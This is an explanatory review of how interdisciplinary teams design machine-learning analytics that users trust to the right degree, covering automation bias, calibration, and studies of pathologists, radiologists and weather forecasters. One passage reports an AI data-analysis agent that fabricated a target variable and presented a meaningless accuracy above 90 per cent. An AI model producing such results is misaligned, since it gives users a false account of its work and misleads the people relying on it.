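# How interdisciplinary teams design machine-learning analytics that users trust to the right degree

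## What does it mean to trust an analytic to the right degree?

A machine-learning analytic is software that turns data into a score, alert, ranking, forecast or summary for a person who then makes a decision. Weather forecasters consult analytics that estimate the chance of hail. Nurses get alerts about patients who may be getting worse, and caseworkers and intelligence analysts get risk scores and ranked lists. These professionals are operational users, meaning that they use the tool in live work, usually with little time and with other information at hand. Every analytic is sometimes wrong, so its value depends on whether users follow its output when it is likely to be right and disregard it when it is likely to be wrong. Designing an analytic that people use this way takes knowledge of their work, of statistics and of human judgement, and one person seldom has all three.

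Research on trust in automation is older than most machine-learning analytics. Much of it comes from human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and err when they work with technical systems, and how to design systems that fit people. Researchers in that field studied autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, and found that people made two opposite mistakes. Some didn't step in when the machine failed, and others refused to use a machine that worked.

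### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

On a spring afternoon, a forecaster at the US National Weather Service might have to decide quickly whether to issue a severe hail warning for a county. A new analytic puts the chance of severe hail there at 70 per cent, and she also has radar, satellite images and several conventional weather models. *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), a review by Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues, describes forecasters as typically working to a deadline with many overlapping sources and new data every few minutes or hours. The review grew out of a workshop of weather, computer and social scientists.

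*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose vocabulary later work still uses, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a user's decision follows the analytic's output. Trustworthiness is how far the analytic deserves trust for the task in hand, and perceived trustworthiness is the user's own estimate of this.

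Trust and reliance often differ. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Operators who are confident in themselves and doubt the machine tend to work by hand. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, give time pressure and conformity with other people as examples of other causes of behaviour that can look like trust. So a team cannot measure the forecaster's trust with a log of warnings or her reliance with a questionnaire.

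Some definitions of trust don't clearly separate it from reliance. McGovern, who directs a US research institute on trustworthy AI for weather, defines trust in the 2025 talk *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* as the degree to which someone relies on, or puts faith in, someone or something. Researchers who adopt this definition will struggle to test whether trust leads to reliance, because it treats the two as the same thing.

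Perceived quality can also differ from actual quality. At a 2024 test event for hazardous-weather forecasting, participants compared seven-day forecasts from three AI weather models with those from the GFS, the conventional American global model. McGovern reports that participants preferred the GFS more often than its objective scores warranted, probably because its maps showed more realistic detail.

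### The two errors

For an output that is plainly right or wrong there are four possibilities.

| | User follows the output | User sets the output aside |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance means following an output that the user should have disregarded, and under-reliance means disregarding one that the user should have followed. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept an automated output instead of checking it themselves, even when other evidence contradicts it.

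The table needs care because people fill it in with hindsight. If an analytic is right in nine out of ten cases like today's and the forecaster has no better information, following it is sound even when it turns out to be wrong. Lee and See likewise accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate although some outcomes will be bad. A single afternoon also can't show whether a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of hail was right or wrong. To use the table, a team has to say which probability should lead to which action, and then look at the pattern over many cases.

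Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described four ways people deal with automation, including use, misuse and disuse. Use means voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, and disuse means neglecting it or using it too little. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted their autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

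The remaining term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so designers and managers are partly to blame for users' errors.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and they often arise because designers set the alarm without considering the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is present. Suppose that 10 patients in 1,000 are deteriorating. An alert catches 9 of them and fires for one in ten of the other 990. That makes 99 false alarms, so only one alert in twelve is true. A nurse who stops running to every alert will sooner or later ignore a real one. This counts as under-reliance in the table, even though her habit is a fairly reasonable response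 to a threshold that somebody else chose.

### Why more trust is the wrong target

Organisations that introduce an analytic often want their staff to trust it more, which can help a sceptical user. Suppose an analytic gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a wrong yes is as harmful as a wrong no. A sceptical user follows 40 of the 80 right outputs and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. She decides correctly in 55 cases, made up of the 40 right outputs she followed and the 15 wrong ones she rejected. If she followed every output, she would decide correctly in 80.

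Her colleague knows the tool's weak spots. He follows 76 of the right outputs and only 6 of the wrong ones, and decides correctly in 90 cases. The same persuasion reduces that to 80. More trust changes nothing for somebody who already follows every output. Raising trust therefore helps the user who trusts too little. The colleague gets 90 cases right instead of 80 because he can tell good outputs from bad, and a higher general level of trust does not supply that ability.

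Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also cite evidence that trust rises for reasons unrelated to the system's capability. Cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a web interface more. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. A redesign that raises trust ratings may therefore leave decisions unchanged or make them worse. Bostrom and colleagues likewise want researchers to move beyond "developing trust" as a goal, partly because trust keeps changing and may not predict use or reliance.

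### What appropriate trust rests on

To match their trust to an analytic's capability, users need information about that capability. Lee and See group this information under performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the automation does, meaning its record, reliability and ability to achieve the user's goals. For the hail analytic, this is a history of its forecasts compared with observed storms, preferably broken down by type of situation, because a single overall figure doesn't show where the tool is weak.

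Process is how the automation works and whether its method suits the situation. In a talk on hazardous-weather forecasting, the meteorologist Hill described random forests, which are models that combine many simple decision trees. Although nobody had trained them to do so, the models had learned long-known relationships, such as the importance of atmospheric instability and wind shear for hail. A forecaster who knows this can compare the relationships the model uses with the ones she relies on. Hill presents such explanations as a way to build trust with forecasters, which is a weaker claim than saying they improve forecasts.

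Purpose is why the designers built the tool and for what range of uses. If they built it for large hail on the Great Plains in spring, a forecaster on the coast in winter should know that she is outside that range.

People seem to distinguish between a system's past performance, the process by which it works, and its designers' intentions. In an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant that Lee and See describe, participants rated their trust on a separate scale for each. Changes in how well the system performed mostly affected the performance ratings, while the presence or absence of a fault affected the process ratings most. People also infer one from another, such as the process from past performance or the designers' intentions from the process. Trust based on only one of these can collapse quickly, but it tends to be stable when it draws on several.

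Lee and See name three qualities of good trust. One is calibration, how closely a person's trust matches the system's capability. A forecaster who treats a mediocre hail analytic as nearly infallible has poor calibration.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. For example, a hospital might have five alerts, with the best right 95% of the time and the worst right about half the time. A nurse who considers them all "fairly good" may judge their average accuracy correctly, but she will still follow the worst alert too often and the best too rarely.

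Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A forecaster with high functional specificity might trust the analytic on where hail will fall but doubt it on the size of the stones. Operators can make such distinctions. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as conditions change. If the nearest radar fails for an hour, trust in a probability that depends on it should drop for that hour and then recover.

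A complicated model may be more accurate but harder to judge. Lee and See (2004) distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from "trustable" automation, which people can trust to the right degree. They suggest, as a question for research, that a simpler and less capable tool could sometimes lead to better decisions because its users would know when not to rely on it.

### Two meanings of calibration

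Trust calibration differs from statistical calibration, which means that an analytic's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30 per cent of the cases it scores at 30 per cent turn out positive. Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and what the analytic can do, both overall and case by case, so it includes resolution and specificity. Either kind of calibration can exist without the other.

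Suppose the analytic's scores are accurate, so that hail falls on three in ten of the days it scores at 30 per cent. A forecaster who reads any score below 50 as "no hail" will still dismiss the scores on days when a warning would have been worth issuing.

Now suppose that the analytic shows 60 per cent on those same days. Its statistical calibration is bad, but a forecaster who has kept a tally for two seasons knows that the score is double the true rate, halves it, and decides well. Research on older automation makes this plausible. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant error did, and that people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. But the forecaster's method is fragile, because a new colleague will not know to halve the score, and the forecaster will keep halving it after the developers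 correct it.

Statistical calibration is also a property of many cases, while a user faces one at a time. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, illustrate the difference with an invented case from military surveillance. A neural network identifies types of enemy vehicle in camera images, and an explanation shows the analyst which image features led to each answer. For one vehicle, the answer depends on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different types of vehicle, so she discounts this answer without giving up on the tool.

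Later, a vehicle appears in a pattern that was absent from the training images. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. An explanation could mislead her here, but a signal of high epistemic uncertainty would help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. (Aleatoric uncertainty, as in a coin toss, remains however much data one collects.) Tomsett and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived. It shows what information people would need to adjust their trust case by case, but not whether real analysts would use it so well.

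### Is trustworthiness in the tool or in the eye of the user?

So far trustworthiness has figured as something an analytic has, which users then judge well or badly. Part of the field rejects that picture.

The US National Science and Technology Council, in a 2019 plan that Bostrom and colleagues quote, called for measuring trustworthiness through benchmarks and standards, with privacy and freedom from inappropriate bias among the requirements alongside performance. On this view, a user's trust is warranted if it matches what the measurements support, and more or less trust than that is an error.

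The opposing position comes from research on weather forecasters. According to Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025), in *(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, trustworthiness in practice is perceptual: users assess whether, when and how far to trust an output, even when the developers have met every standard. It also depends on context, such as the stakes and the time available. McGovern, a co-author, summarised this in her talk as "Trust is relational and trustworthiness is perceptual". Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons. First, people filter information about a tool through their feelings, which can spread from one component or moment to another in ways that a change in context would not predict. Second, trust is social, because several forecasters deal with the same guidance and with one another, inside an organisation with its own purposes.

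Interviews with 29 National Weather Service forecasters, held between October 2021 and July 2023, give this view some support. McGovern reports that the forecasters came to trust new guidance in overlapping phases. They were first exposed to it, then questioned it away from live work, then watched it in real time and perhaps used it. One of their worries was over-reliance on AI products beyond the applications or data for which developers had trained them. The interviews are good evidence about how forecasters form a judgement, but they cannot show whether that judgement was correct.

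Taken literally, the perceptual view means that trustworthiness is only what users perceive, so nobody can say that a forecaster trusted a tool too much, and over-reliance loses its meaning. Bostrom and colleagues do not take the view that far. They describe reconciling the two positions as work in progress, and suggest that a gap between perceived trust and trustworthiness by some standard could show where to intervene.

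Schlicker and colleagues offer a more workable solution by distinguishing a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a person perceives, which she infers from cues. Her assessment can be wrong because the available cues are irrelevant, relevant cues are missing, or she fails to notice relevant cues or weighs them badly. Her assessment then becomes a cue for other people, which is how a tool acquires a reputation on a ward or in a forecast office. Because the model is conceptual, a team can use it to decide where to look for faults, but not to estimate how common each fault is.

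The relational view is right that how much trust a tool deserves depends on the task and on what other information the user has. This is easy to miss under the standards view. A hail probability may greatly help a forecaster with poor radar coverage but add nothing for one who can already see the storm. A benchmark score alone doesn't capture that difference, so trustworthiness has to be defined for a given task.

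People may continue to disagree about what trust means. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition to differences of worldview. It distinguishes people who treat trust as measurement, as a relation between agents, as a question of power, or as a matter of everyday checking. That may well be true of policy debates, but a design team can work without a shared definition if it agrees on which decision the analytic serves and what would count as a good decision.

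Under the standards view, a team should define criteria, test the analytic against them, publish the results and state the intended use. Under the relational view, it should study users in their own setting, bring them into development early, and keep following their judgements after release. A team can do both, though the relational work takes more of everybody's time, and Bostrom and colleagues worry about wearing out participants. McGovern concludes that attention to both the AI and its potential users is more likely to yield AI that is "deemed trustworthy, trusted, and used". Such a tool can still lead its users into error, so a team that works closely with users needs a separate check on the decisions those users make.

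### Three kinds of expertise

Domain experts, such as forecasters and nurses, know which decisions matter and which cues bear on them. Without them, a team can build a model on a meaningless cue, as in the camouflage example. Statisticians and machine-learning specialists work out what a score means and how often it fails. Without them, a team may ignore the base rate and give users too many false alarms. Human-factors researchers study how users make decisions and predict how they will treat an output. Their methods include cognitive task analysis, which uses interviews and observation to identify experts' cues, judgements and strategies. Without these researchers, a team tends to assume that people will use a good tool well.

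That last assumption is widespread in at least one field. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined American military research on human-machine teams and found less work on trust itself than on technical features, such as transparency, reliability and robustness, meant to "build trust into the system". It judged that calibrating trust requires these features and also research on users' attitudes and the changing conditions in which they work.

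## Why do skilled users rely too much or too little?

A useful analytic can mislead the same specialists it helps. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Pathologists make this estimate routinely, because genetic tests on a tumour need a sample with enough tumour DNA. Just over half of the experts had more than 15 years of experience. All 28 first worked without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had ten seconds each for half of the images.

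With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side with the AI. The paper reports this 7 per cent as its rate of automation bias. In another 29 estimates, the AI was right and the expert corrected an earlier mistake. So the estimates became more accurate on average, but experts who followed the AI across the threshold ended up wrong slightly more often than right.

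The 560 estimates include many where this error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must therefore be higher than 7 per cent among cases where a correct expert saw a wrong output. However, no group repeated the task without AI, and pathologists' estimates of this kind vary a good deal, so a few of the 38 might have crossed the threshold anyway.

### How over-reliance develops

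Checking takes effort, which seems wasted when a tool is usually right. Suppose an analytic is right in 98 cases out of 100. A user who checks every output will find nothing wrong 98 times, so she will probably start to check less. Human-factors researchers call this complacency. It saves her time when the output is right, but makes her more likely to miss the two errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, served to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 per cent of the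 time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 to 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong, depending on their experience.

Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much seeing them contributed to the later fall in accuracy. It also compares good advice with bad advice, so the fall combines the loss of helpful suggestions with the harm from misleading ones. Other work suggests that misleading suggestions caused some of the fall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made accuracy lower than it was without AI.

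Users can also go wrong without ever deciding to accept an output. Anchoring is the tendency of an early piece of information, such as a number on the screen, to pull later judgements towards it. Researchers often measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI, which gives its advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. She might well describe her decision as independent because she rejected the AI's number, even though her estimate crossed the 25 per cent threshold.

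Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much experts' final estimates depended on the AI's estimate (a weight of 0.44) and on their own earlier estimate (0.55). People usually give advice a weight of about 0.3, according to research cited in the paper. A weight near one half can be sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good. The problem is that the AI's estimate still influenced experts, though less, when it was worse than their own. The regression probably overstates this influence somewhat, because the AI and the experts were estimating the same quantity, so even a second unaided estimate would tend to agree with the AI's.

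Workload could make these problems worse, because a hurried person has less attention left for checking. In the pathology experiment, the ten-second limit raised the weight on the AI's number from 0.41 to 0.48. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 estimates with the limit and 19 of 280 without it, but the overturned estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Giving the advice more weight can move estimates further without moving more of them across the threshold.

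That comparison is only suggestive, because it has just 19 cases on each side and the researchers did not test it statistically. The study also used a countdown on each image, whereas pathologists usually face time pressure from a long queue of specimens. Some earlier studies found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, while others found that they relied on it less, plausibly because reading an output also takes time.

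### When checking costs more than the answer

Some errors are much harder to find than to produce. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals, including designers, software engineers and data scientists, use an AI agent to analyze data. An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, here by writing and running code. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

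The written task stated that the data did not record who had left. When the researchers simply gave the agent the task, it made up a substitute for the missing information from some of the columns, then predicted that substitute from the same columns. The resulting accuracy was above 90 per cent but meaningless. This error, called label leakage, appeared in 11 of the 20 submitted analyses. Finding it takes much longer than reading an accuracy figure, because the user has to trace how the code built the variable it predicts.

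Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid analysis. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and reported less mental effort, but their work did not receive better ratings. The paper presents these findings as hypotheses for larger studies, which is fair with 20 participants.

Access to AI advice can also affect whether people think they know enough to answer a question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 participants in total. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The researchers chose questions that this model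 nearly always got wrong.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and those with AI declined 6 per cent. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared unrequested, as most alerts do, those shares were 35 per cent and 1 per cent. Across the conditions that did not pay for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly and people with AI 9.2 per cent. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI reported an average of 30 out of 100 and people with AI 76.

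The experiments tested online volunteers on film trivia, not professionals at their own work. They also don't show whether people give up saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. For professionals, the equivalent of saying "I don't know" would be ordering another test or asking a colleague. If a plausible output makes those steps feel unnecessary, a wrong answer is less likely to be caught.

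Some evidence suggests that AI raises professionals' confidence too. The pathology experts' average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and they relied on the AI more in cases where they felt more confident while using it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for revising their readings. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, which is a good reason to revise. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, so they had become surer, apparently without having seen anything new.

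### Why good outputs go unused

Early research on algorithms concentrated on the opposite problem, people relying on them too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which participants chose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, still describes algorithm aversion as the opposite of automation bias.

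An early error damages trust more than a later one because the user has little else to go on. Suppose a tool is right 95 per cent of the time but gets one of its first five cases wrong. The user has seen it succeed only 80 per cent of the time. Her estimate will improve if she keeps using the tool, but if she stops looking at it, she never sees the later successes. Her mistake can then last indefinitely, whereas over-reliance produces failures that somebody may notice.

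Later work suggests that people do not always abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. In that experiment (Klingbeil et al., 2024), trust ratings fell after the errors, but reliance fell less, and participants continued to rely on the AI too much.

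The two results may differ because the tasks did. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between an algorithm and a person for a whole set of future forecasts. People who receive advice case by case never have to make that choice. They keep seeing the advice, and it can still influence them after their opinion of the tool has dropped. No experiment here compares the two arrangements directly, so this is only a likely explanation. It suggests that an early error will cause more disuse where users must take a deliberate step to consult the tool.

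Experts also reject outputs that conflict with what they know. They are often right to do so, as when the surveillance analyst discounts an answer based on camouflage. But if they dismiss every disagreement, the analytic can't correct their mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues thought their pathologists were reluctant to accept contradictory AI suggestions, whether right or wrong. The pathologists switched to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 estimates. This is weaker evidence of reluctance than it seems, because the 560 include all the cases where expert and AI already agreed.

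A trial with physicians gives a stronger hint that good advice goes unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses of written cases. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with the model or with conventional resources only. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. These figures come from a review that summarises the trial, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

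So the physicians had access to better answers and made little use of them. The scores are consistent with two explanations. The physicians may have preferred their own diagnoses when the model disagreed, or they may have lacked skill with the tool and never seen its best answers because they asked it poor questions.

Other outputs go unused because they repeat what users already know. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved the performance of less-experienced physicians but not of specialists in blood diseases. A specialist who repeatedly learns nothing from these lists has good reason to stop reading them, but she will then miss the rare case in which a list includes something she overlooked. False alarms can produce the same habit faster. The study measured diagnoses and does not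 report whether specialists had stopped reading the lists, so the link between unhelpful output and disuse is an inference.

Fear of blame can make users rely on analytics too much or too little, depending on which mistake their organisation is more likely to hold against them. A nurse who overrides an alert leaves a record that will look bad if the patient deteriorates, so she may follow alerts that she doubts. A caseworker who must defend her decision in court may avoid a score that she can't explain.

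The available experiments cover only one part of this, accountability for accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people accountable for accuracy made fewer errors of following a recommendation despite contrary evidence. Marcoccia and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an experiment where some participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. These participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with AI available rose from 11 to 16 per cent. But the AI was nearly always wrong, so using it less could hardly hurt them. With a good tool, the same caution might have made them less accurate. Losing ten cents is also a much weaker form of accountability than facing a complaint or a lawsuit.

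### What does expertise protect against?

Experience clearly helps in some studies and barely in others. Two radiology experiments are useful here because both gave readers false suggestions and grouped them by experience. One is the mammography experiment, and the other is *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in an artery.

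| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Artery scans rated normal: no AI | Artery scans rated normal: false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

False marks on the artery scans did not visibly change how often the most experienced readers called a scan normal, but wrong suggestions on mammograms misled the most experienced radiologists more than half the time.

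Part of the gap comes from the experiments' different baselines. The artery experiment compares false marks with no AI, while the mammography experiment compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so its fall looks larger. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists less vigilant.

The kind of output probably also matters. A mark on a scan shows the reader where to look. The false marks included a harmless widening where a small artery branches off, which a very experienced reader can recognise. A suggested BI-RADS rating summarises the whole image on a graded scale, so it gives the reader no single spot to inspect. This explanation fits the figures, but each group in the artery experiment contributed only 30 readings of falsely marked scans, and a larger study might well find that the false marks did affect the experts.

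Other research suggests that skilled users may be worse at catching AI errors that are harder to check. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, in which 6.5 per cent of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented statements. Cardiologists who oversaw the model caught most of them. In one example, the model reported a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention, which a reader can check against the record. The medical-education review describes users deferring more to AI as verification becomes more difficult. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

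Relying on a tool less is different from relying on it more selectively. In the pathology experiment, reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, from under five years to five to ten and so on. That makes a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups, though the least experienced group had only two participants. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced pathologists, by relying on the AI less, may also underuse accurate advice.

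The mammography figures are better evidence that experienced radiologists can resist bad suggestions without also rejecting good ones. Very experienced radiologists did as well as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was right, and were correct more than twice as often as them when it was wrong.

Knowing about AI may offer less protection than knowing the task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could read ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

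About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, but only three had flawed recommendations, so the harm on those three was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. It does show that flawed recommendations still misled physicians after such training, even when consulting the AI was optional.

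Task expertise can also slow the work. In the data-analysis study, experts more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and examined what the agent had produced. Being more involved in these ways was associated with understanding the analysis better but having a less complete one at the end of the 30 minutes. Experts can only protect themselves this way if they have time to check, and being judged on how many cases they finish by a deadline gives them a reason to stop checking.

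## How does users' expertise become design requirements?

Skilled users can catch an analytic's mistakes if they know what to look for and have time to look. To design around that skill, a team has to find out what it consists of, but experts often can't explain it when asked directly. Much of their work is recognising situations. One weather forecaster described experience as a mental "catalog or library" of which models do well in which conditions. A developer who asks this forecaster for a list of wanted features won't get that knowledge.

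### Drawing out what experts know

Many methods of cognitive task analysis draw out this knowledge by first asking about a specific event, because people describe one difficult event in more detail than their work in general. In the critical incident technique, an interviewer asks an expert to recall such an event, then asks what she noticed, what she thought was happening and why she acted as she did.

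The critical decision method is similar and follows a single task from beginning to end. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues used it in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* to interview six defence intelligence analysts. Each analyst described a memorable piece of work, and a researcher arranged the statements in a diagram, from the signal that prompted the work to the final claim. The analyst then checked the diagram.

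The interviews led to a requirement that analysts might never have asked for. Analysts learn what is normal in their subject by regularly reading incoming reports, so they notice when something changes. Software that extracted names and places from the reports into a database would spare them this reading, but Hepenstal and colleagues argue that it would also leave them less able to spot the changes that call for analysis. A team that builds such software should therefore give analysts another way to gain this background knowledge, such as a visual display of the incoming material. Six interviews make this risk plausible, but they can't show how much skill analysts would lose.

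Another method, the knowledge audit, uses prepared questions about different aspects of expertise, such as anticipating, noticing and improvising. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, adapted it for people who use telescopes to track satellites for the US Space Force. The researchers wanted requirements for MACHINA, software that takes an operator's objective, such as keeping track of one satellite, and schedules a worldwide network of telescopes to meet it. They interviewed seven or eight people (the paper's text and table differ) with nine months to 40 years of experience.

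One prepared interview question was "What historical information do you need to anticipate what will happen next?" Operators said they would want to know an object's past manoeuvres and when a telescope had last observed it. The researchers turned this into a requirement that MACHINA supply historical data, so that operators can spot anomalies and decide how soon to look again. At least two researchers independently reviewed the notes from each interview, and the team produced 22 requirements.

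Four operators also used a whiteboard to draw the display they wanted, which had a timeline marking successful observations in green and missed ones in red. Telescopes often miss an observation, and operators can usually wait for the next scheduled one, so they wanted to choose the few observations for which a miss should trigger an alert. A developer who didn't know this might well have set an alert for every miss and taught the operators to ignore the alerts.

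Some answers set limits on what the software should do. One operator did not want MACHINA to decide which objects mattered most, because people know about political events and changes in a commander's intentions, and the software doesn't. Fitzgerald and colleagues argue that meeting such requirements will promote trust, but they did not test this by comparing a version of MACHINA that met the requirements with one that didn't.

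Thinking aloud is useful once the team has something to show people. Participants say whatever goes through their minds as they work, without analysing or justifying it, so researchers hear about confusion when it happens. One forecaster looking at a new storm product noticed that it had left some storms on the radar image unmarked, and wanted to know how the model defined a storm. The developers could answer that with a sentence of documentation once they knew users would need it.

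### What forecasters want to know about a new tool

That forecaster was one of 16 from the US National Weather Service whom Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. The researchers, from the institute that McGovern directs, held the interviews online between October 2021 and May 2022. Most lasted about an hour and a half. These interviews probably overlap with the 29 that McGovern described in her talk.

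Each forecaster saw one of two prototypes that were new to them. Seven saw a random forest that gave the probability of severe hail, meaning stones at least 2.54 centimetres across. Nine saw a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used on images, that predicted "storm mode". It gave the probabilities that a storm would be a supercell, part of a line of storms, or disorganised. Both prototypes made forecasts up to 36 hours ahead. Their developers took no part in the interviews or the analysis, which probably made criticism easier.

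Before the interview, the forecasters thought of a recent severe-weather event that had been hard to forecast. With that event in mind, they rated 20 features or pieces of information about a forecasting tool as essential, useful or unnecessary. They did this twice, once for learning a new tool and once for using it in live work.

In the interview, participants saw a slide with basic information about the prototype and rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then thought aloud while reading about six of its attributes, four shared by both prototypes and two specific to that prototype. They sorted each attribute by whether it increased, decreased or did not affect the prototype's trustworthiness, and then rated the prototype again.

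| Attribute | Prototype | Increased | No effect | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (how well past forecasts matched events) | Both | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Modelling technique | Both | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training of the model | Both | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | Both | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display | Storm mode | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model | Storm mode | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables | Hail | 5 | 2 | 0 |
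| Comparison with an official hail forecast | Hail | 4 | 3 | 0 |

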